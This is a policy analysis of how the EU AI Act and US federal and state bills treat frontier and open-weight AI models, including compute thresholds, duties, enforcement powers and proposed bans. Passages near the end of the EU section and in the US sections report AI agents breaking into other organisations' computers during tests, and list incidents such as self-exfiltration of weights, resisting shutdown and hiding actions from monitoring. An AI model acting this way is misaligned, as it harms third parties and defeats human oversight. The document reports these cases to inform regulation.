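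The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, would instead reward companies for openness. Laboratories that wanted antitrust protection for cooperating on security would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute believes such models are possible but admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions is narrow. It would narrow further if Chinese companies began to publish models that an American evaluator would reject.

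## What the EU AI Act requires of the largest open-source models

The EU AI Act lets developers publish the weights of a model of any size, but it imposes duties on those who do. A free and open-source licence removes some of these duties for smaller models but none for the largest. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

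The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply much of the detail the Act leaves out. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Which models count as general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Nobody could list all those tasks, so the Commission uses a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that much computation, so the test covers many models far below the frontier.

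The compute threshold has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. An unusually versatile model still counts as general-purpose if its training compute is below the threshold.

The duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The model can be free, but its release must be part of a commercial activity. Uploading the weights to a public website where Europeans can download them counts as placing the model on the market. The provider is then the developer, not the website that hosts the files.

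### When a model enters the stricter class

The heaviest duties apply to systemic-risk models. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' wide reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Such a risk can spread as other businesses build on the model.

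Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. Designation matters because some strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, fall below the compute threshold.

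The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer threw away. It excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model that the developer distils into a smaller one. Developers can therefore still use distillation to keep a capable model below the threshold. The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 might have used slightly more than 10^25.

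Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass the threshold. Companies reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run. The Commission should therefore hear about most large runs around the time they begin. The provider must report the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how it calculated it, but doesn't have to wait for a reply before proceeding.

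The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it thinks a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The provider must meet all its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but they can return if the facts change.

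The Commission judges whether a model is "most advanced" by comparing it with the best current models, not against a fixed level. As those models improve, a provider whose model was trained with 4 × 10^25 operations gets a stronger case for leaving the class. This keeps the list of regulated models manageable, but it is a strange result for safety, since a model that could help someone make a weapon doesn't become less dangerous when a better one appears. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new Act.

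### What an open-source licence changes

By default, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build the model into their own products, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The model's licence affects these duties.

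| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model with an open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
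| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act removes the documentation duties because anyone can already examine a model whose weights, architecture and instructions are public. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data, so developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

A model qualifies as open-source only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution, or require companies with more than a certain number of users to sign a separate agreement. Many models that people call open-source fail at least one of these conditions. The licence can require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It can also forbid dangerous uses,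 provided the limits are proportionate and don't single out particular groups.

The provider must not charge for the model either. Offering it free to universities but charging businesses disqualifies it, and so does making it available only on a website that carries paid advertising. The provider may sell optional support or a premium version as long as people can use the free model without them.

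A developer whose licence fails these tests may still publish its model. It loses only the exemption from paperwork that a qualifying licence gives ordinary models. Developers of systemic-risk models have the same duties under any licence.

### The four extra duties

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission summarises as model evaluation, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third is for providers of systemic-risk models.

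Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show the AI Office how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. They can also expect more requests for information. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which published Llama 3.1, did not sign but has the same legal duties as the signatories.

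The provider must evaluate the model using standardised methods and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm. The code asks signatories to draw out as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could. For an open-weight model, that should mean testing it after someone has trained it not to refuse harmful requests.

Signatories assess and mitigate the dangers of developing, releasing and using a model, and continue to do so for as long as it is in use. They must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and promise to go ahead only if they judge that the model is within that limit. The developer of an open model has fewer precautions to choose from, since it can't monitor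 or ban users after release. It can still, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data or keep the weights private.

Providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission says these include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious security breaches at the developer, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. Under the code, the deadline for a first report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The developer of a published model may have to learn of incidents from researchers or the news, while a company that runs its own model can often find them in its records.

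The cybersecurity duty protects the model and the computers that hold it, mainly against theft. Once the developer has published the weights, little is left to steal, and the code's security commitments for that model end. Until then, open models need security too, because a thief who publishes the weights early prevents the developer from deciding after testing to keep them private.

These duties are therefore most useful before an open model is released, although its developer can still test it and warn users afterwards.

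Providers of models released before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission doesn't expect them to retrain these models or recover missing information about training data where this is impossible or disproportionately costly, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

### Two open models under the rules

Suppose two companies outside the EU each publish a new open-weight model in 2026 under a qualifying licence. One company trained its model with 3 × 10^24 operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 used, and the other with 4 × 10^25, about as many as Llama 3.1 405B used.

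The first model is general-purpose, but its training compute is well below the systemic-risk threshold, even if the estimate is 30 percent too low. Its developer needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. It doesn't have to notify the Commission, test for dangerous capabilities or appoint a European representative.

If the model turns out to be as capable as the most advanced models, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. But the Commission may not learn about the model until its weights have been released, which is too late to keep them private. Designation could still make the developer assess the damage and take more care with its next model.

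The second developer has to estimate its compute before training and notify the Commission. It needs a European representative, full documentation, evaluations, a plan for reducing the risks and adequate protection for the weights. It can then publish the model without asking for approval. If it believes the model is no longer close to the frontier, it can say so in its notification, but it must follow the rules until the Commission agrees.

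Other companies may build on either model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the second model, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would take 10,000 H100 chips more than five weeks. The modified version would then be a systemic-risk model too. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model, or a third of 10^23 for an ordinary one. The new provider has to document only its own changes, but for a systemic-risk model it takes on all the Article 55 duties.

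Someone who trains away a model's refusals usually needs only a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rules for providers won't apply to them. The limit spares thousands of small businesses that adapt a model for harmless purposes. It also means only the original developer has to plan for the removal of the model's safeguards. The Commission admits that few modifications reach the limit today and calls it primarily forward-looking.

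### Why this is not a cap

The threshold of 10^25 operations determines which duties apply to a model but doesn't limit its size. The Commission decides whether a model belongs in the stricter class, but developers don't need its approval to train or release one. Of the five levels described at the start, the Act combines disclosure and safeguards.

The closest the code comes to a limit is signatories' promise not to proceed if the risks are unacceptable. A signatory that released a model above its own limit would break its commitment, and the AI Office could investigate. But the company sets the limit and is the first to judge whether a model exceeds it, and it normally gives the AI Office its report on the model by the time of release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also put the responsibility on the company, saying that if it considers its system very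 dangerous, it should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The duties still take time to meet, and a cautious company may delay a release to finish its tests. Other companies may withhold a model from Europe, but that wouldn't stop them from training larger ones.

### The power to withdraw a model

The Commission can restrict a model after its release. Article 91 lets it demand information from the provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so.

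Under Article 93 the Commission can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that a spokesman confirmed in September 2026 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Such an order would be a restriction, but only on a particular model after an investigation. Like any recall, it would work much better against a closed model than an open one.

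Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, even a small laboratory with almost no sales. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. For a company that expects a new model to bring in many billions, losing the European market would probably be a greater threat than the fine.

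### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026. Virkkunen said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about 20 companies received requests about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

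The safety questions covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Open-source developers must also publish that summary, and that requirement is the part of the Act most likely to affect smaller open models. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

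The most serious cases involve closed models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies informed the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked them for more details, including whether the incidents had affected anyone in the EU.

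Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had not announced any fine under the Act's model rules or ordered any company to withdraw a model.

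The proceedings could settle how far the Act applies before a model's release, which matters even more for open models. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers the two companies' incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules don't cover research and testing at all.

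The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Article 55 also lists development as a source of risk, and the guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run. They treat internal use as a market release when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers.

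The Commission's reading seems strong for a model already on sale in Europe that its developer continues to improve, but weaker for a model that has never been released and may never be. If the Court of Justice took the narrower view, the AI Office would have little power over an open-weight model until its release.

### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer can avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a European business builds the model into a product anyway, that business becomes the provider and takes on those duties. This closes a loophole, but it could leave a small company responsible for evaluating a model that it didn't train and may not fully understand.

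The Commission has most leverage over companies that earn money in Europe. A laboratory that only publishes weights may have no European customers, offices or bank accounts, so the Commission would probably struggle to collect a fine. An open-source developer below the threshold doesn't need a European representative whom the Commission could contact.

Foreign governments can also delay testing. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. Open-weight models are easier to test because the AI Office can download a published model and test it without anyone's help. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, but the AI Office has only about 125 staff for all its work, which Benifei says is far too few.

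Enforcement also carries political risk. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with very serious consequences. A large fine under the AI Act would probably provoke him again, so the Commission has a reason unrelated to the evidence to move slowly.

### How competition shaped the rules

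The Act's rules for models were nearly much weaker. In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the Act, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France was home to Mistral AI and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two young companies that their governments hoped could compete with American companies.

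The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the two sides reached a compromise in December. Concern for European companies made the rules lighter, but they still became law. The compromise imposed some obligations on every general-purpose model and heavy ones only on the largest, and developers could show compliance by following a code of practice. Within days, President Macron complained that Europe was regulating faster and more strictly than its competitors.

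In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the AI Omnibus, which the Commission had promoted as a way to reduce the burden on European business. The technical standards that companies needed were also late. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028.

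The Omnibus delays apply to a different part of the Act and did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

The difference fits the theory of regulatory competition fairly well. High-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, who can lobby their own governments. The systemic-risk duties affect perhaps a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, so the EU has less to lose by being strict with them. Mistral is an exception because it is French, and the EU wants more companies like it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the EU as a distant third in the AI race and keen to catch up.

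Virkkunen uses competition as an argument for the rules. She told reporters that global competition is so intense that companies may release products they haven't tested enough, and she predicted that serious incidents would soon change the minds of countries that now refuse to regulate AI. She also said the most important task is to develop European models faster, so that Europe does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Europe could pursue both aims under the present Act, but if a European company reached the frontier, the Commission would have to enforce the Act's heaviest duties against a firm it had helped to build.

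Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has proposed talks with the leading laboratories about pacing AI development. The Act gives her no power to set that pace, so slowing it would require the laboratories' consent or a new law.

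## The United States: from reporting rules to proposed bans

A limit on large models would affect mostly American companies, but no federal law restricts what they may train. For about 15 months, developers had to report the largest training runs. Since then the federal government has relied on developers' voluntary promises, while several states have passed safety laws and members of Congress have proposed measures as strong as a permanent ban.

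### The 2023 reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the weights, and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

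The rules required disclosure, the lightest of the five levels of intervention. A company that reported alarming test results could still release its model. But a government can stop a dangerous training run only if it knows about the run, so the reports could have been a first step towards a restriction.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new one that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The old order had never stopped developers from building larger models, but its repeal meant that federal officials would hear about the largest training runs only if companies chose to tell them.

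Officials have usually cited competition with China as the reason not to go further, and Democrats have done so too. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a moratorium on AI development "idiocy" and said it "simply means China's going to move quicker". Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He apparently meant AI in general, since he announced in the same speech that federal documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super".

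### Pre-emption and the White House accord

When federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law, it often sets a federal standard in its place. The first attempt to pre-empt state AI laws included no such standard. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws to a budget bill, which the Senate could pass without the usual 60 votes. In *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States Off at the Knees* (2025), Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, called the provision a major step backwards. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order.

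Later proposals offered supporters of state regulation something in return for pre-emption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call reported that it would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. But the draft would also have required large developers to undergo independent audits, an idea that IAPP's *A view from DC* traced to Illinois.

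The administration has preferred voluntary measures, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord left room for later regulation but mostly consisted of voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

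The accord falls below the first of the five levels because each level starts with a requirement on developers. An auditor under the accord might persuade or embarrass a company into delaying a model, but nobody could order the company to stop. Companies may still hesitate to break a public promise to a president whose government is also a large customer.

### What the states require

California came close to a stronger law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut everything down, including the training run. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill did not create a licence, because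 no official would have had to approve the plan. But the state's attorney general could have sued over a violation, and a judge might then have halted the work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. With so many companies to lose, the state has a strong reason to avoid being the first to regulate heavily.

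A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban out. Illinois SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, also lists a narrower Connecticut law on whistleblowers and internal reporting of risks.

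| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main demands | Level of intervention | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training, no release at unreasonable risk | Safeguards | Possibly, through a court |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Disclosure and light safeguards | No |
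| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure and light safeguards | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audit of compliance | Safeguards | No |

SB 53 lets California fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If the framework promised a pause under certain conditions, the state could fine the company for continuing development. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so a state that enforces companies' own promises cannot count on those promises staying strict.

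These laws could still affect a later restriction. They give at least some officials information about frontier models that the federal government no longer requires companies to report, and they give companies operating in several states a reason to want one national rule. In September 2026, Newsom also signed an executive order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

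### The Frontier Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the Frontier Act, on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The bill's duties grow with the size of the company:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks.
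- A large developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit. It qualifies if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million over the past three years.
- A very large developer must also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate. The limits are $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

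Most of this concerns disclosure and safeguards. The exception is Section 8, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power goes further than the European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market, because it clearly covers models that a company is still training or uses only internally.

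Under the procedure described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an independent assessor that decides a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding, lasts up to 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

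The definitions determine how often the Secretary could use this power. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be some way off. A judge might well read an emergency power more narrowly and expect evidence that the harm itself was close.

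Under either reading, the Secretary would need evidence about a particular model, so it would be difficult to stop a training run merely because nobody knew what the larger model could do. The bill also creates no approval process, so a company could begin a run of any size without permission.

The threshold will also cover less over time. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the government could raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers could therefore build equally dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The drafters seem to have worried more about burdening small companies as computing power becomes cheaper.

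The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the bill, likes that specialists would assess the companies and the Commerce Department would step in only in an emergency. This arrangement depends on assessors being expert and independent. The bill requires licensed assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but very large developers would still choose and hire their own, much as companies hire their financial auditors.

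In exchange for these duties, the bill would bar states from adding new ones on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says this is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Section 8 would also be the only power federal officials could use to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would amend homeland security law. Its emergency power would start after something had gone wrong, later than the Frontier Act's.

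The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

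| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Computing power worth more than $100 million |
| Trigger for an order | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Mainly the running and use of a system |
| Length of the order | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No set limit |
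| Maximum fine for defying it | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Some incidents count even if they cause no damage, such as when a system interferes with an order to shut it down, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal nobody intended. The Secretary could therefore act on a warning sign, which makes this trigger easier to meet in some ways than the Frontier Act's.

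But the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". If it had been in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the company could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that a test is no longer in a controlled environment once the agents are inside somebody else's computers. The bill's wording leaves unclear which argument is right, which is a serious gap because many of the summer's incidents began in tests.

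The bill would probably not let the government stop the training of a new model. The actions it lists apply to systems that are already running, and it would not cover a laboratory without a commercial product. It also could not make a developer shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. The bill is mostly a safeguard, but it includes an emergency power to restrict a system after an incident.

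By 5 October its cosponsors were mostly Democrats but included two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

### The Sanders-Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would reach all five levels. Besides the permanent ban, the pause and the system of approvals, it would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence that could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the threshold for the pause is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Frontier Act's threshold. The length of the pause would depend on how fast the government could hire staff and write rules.

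The bill could clearly stop a training run, and its prison terms of up to 20 years would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sanders had first proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, in a bill he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* described the moratorium as a pause in AI development. When he announced the proposed ban on 3 September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the bill.

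Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence slightly in September. The summary they released on 3 September covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The version they presented on 23 September covered only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Somebody would still have to decide which domains count and how to measure abilities in them.

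A second part of the ban, which may matter more in practice, covers any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first of six such traits, "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. If that is true, Reason argues, the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have.

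This objection is hard to dismiss. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The sponsors may want to stop such systems, since Casar has said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But the ban would then cover current products from the start, and people who supported it as a precaution against a hypothetical technology might change their minds.

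Gary Marcus objected on the day of the announcement, before the full text was out. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years, and he has long wanted a federal AI agency. But he opposed a permanent ban by one country because he thought it would be too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI systems and neglected the harms AI is already causing.

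His preferred alternative would still restrict development. He endorsed a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre under which developers could build more capable general systems only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. This prior-approval rule might stop the same training runs as a ban for many years, but a company that solved the safety problem could proceed without waiting for a new act of Congress. The rule would also give companies a commercial reason to work on the problem.

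The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that generally favours lighter rules for technology, called a ban a "profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Unlike the objection about China, this one would still apply if every other country agreed to stop. Sanders accepts that other countries would have to take part eventually, and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union as a precedent. His bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy, but the domestic pause would take effect without them.

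### Other bills before Congress

Republicans have also proposed strong federal oversight. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, almost a year before the summer's incidents. The Department of Energy would test the most powerful models, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would forbid a company to release such a model unless it cooperated with the programme, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The provision resembles a licence but works as a safeguard if a company only has to take part in the tests, not pass them.

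Other lawmakers were working on narrower measures in September 2026. One bill would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track and control AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision. John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was revising an older AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who had argued a year earlier against burdening developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, drafts would have made companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause.

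### What changed the politics

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests. Sanders's office cited these incidents as a reason for the proposed ban, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Lieu said in an August interview that they made his bill more urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

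The incidents probably improved the bills' chances of passing more than they influenced what the bills say. The text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, and the Frontier Act grew out of the draft released in June. Most of the cosponsors listed for the Kill Switch Act joined in September and October. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and several heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. The House had also just returned from its summer break, so the dates alone can't show which of these events persuaded the cosponsors.

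Trump was not persuaded. In September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

Polls found the public more worried than the president. In an AP-NORC survey in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, cites similar figures, with 67 percent saying AI is developing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. He also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

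Someone can think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs, electricity bills or schools, without wanting the government to cap training. The question about safety rules is a closer test of support for a cap because it mentions a trade-off, but those rules could just mean audits and incident reports. Neither question covers whether people would accept a pause if China carried on. The polls are good evidence that a politician can safely support regulation, but weaker evidence that voters want a ban.

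Local votes are similarly ambiguous. Landes counts roughly 45 ballot measures on data centres in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. If enough communities refused new data centres, they could slow the growth of training compute even if their votes weren't about AI safety.

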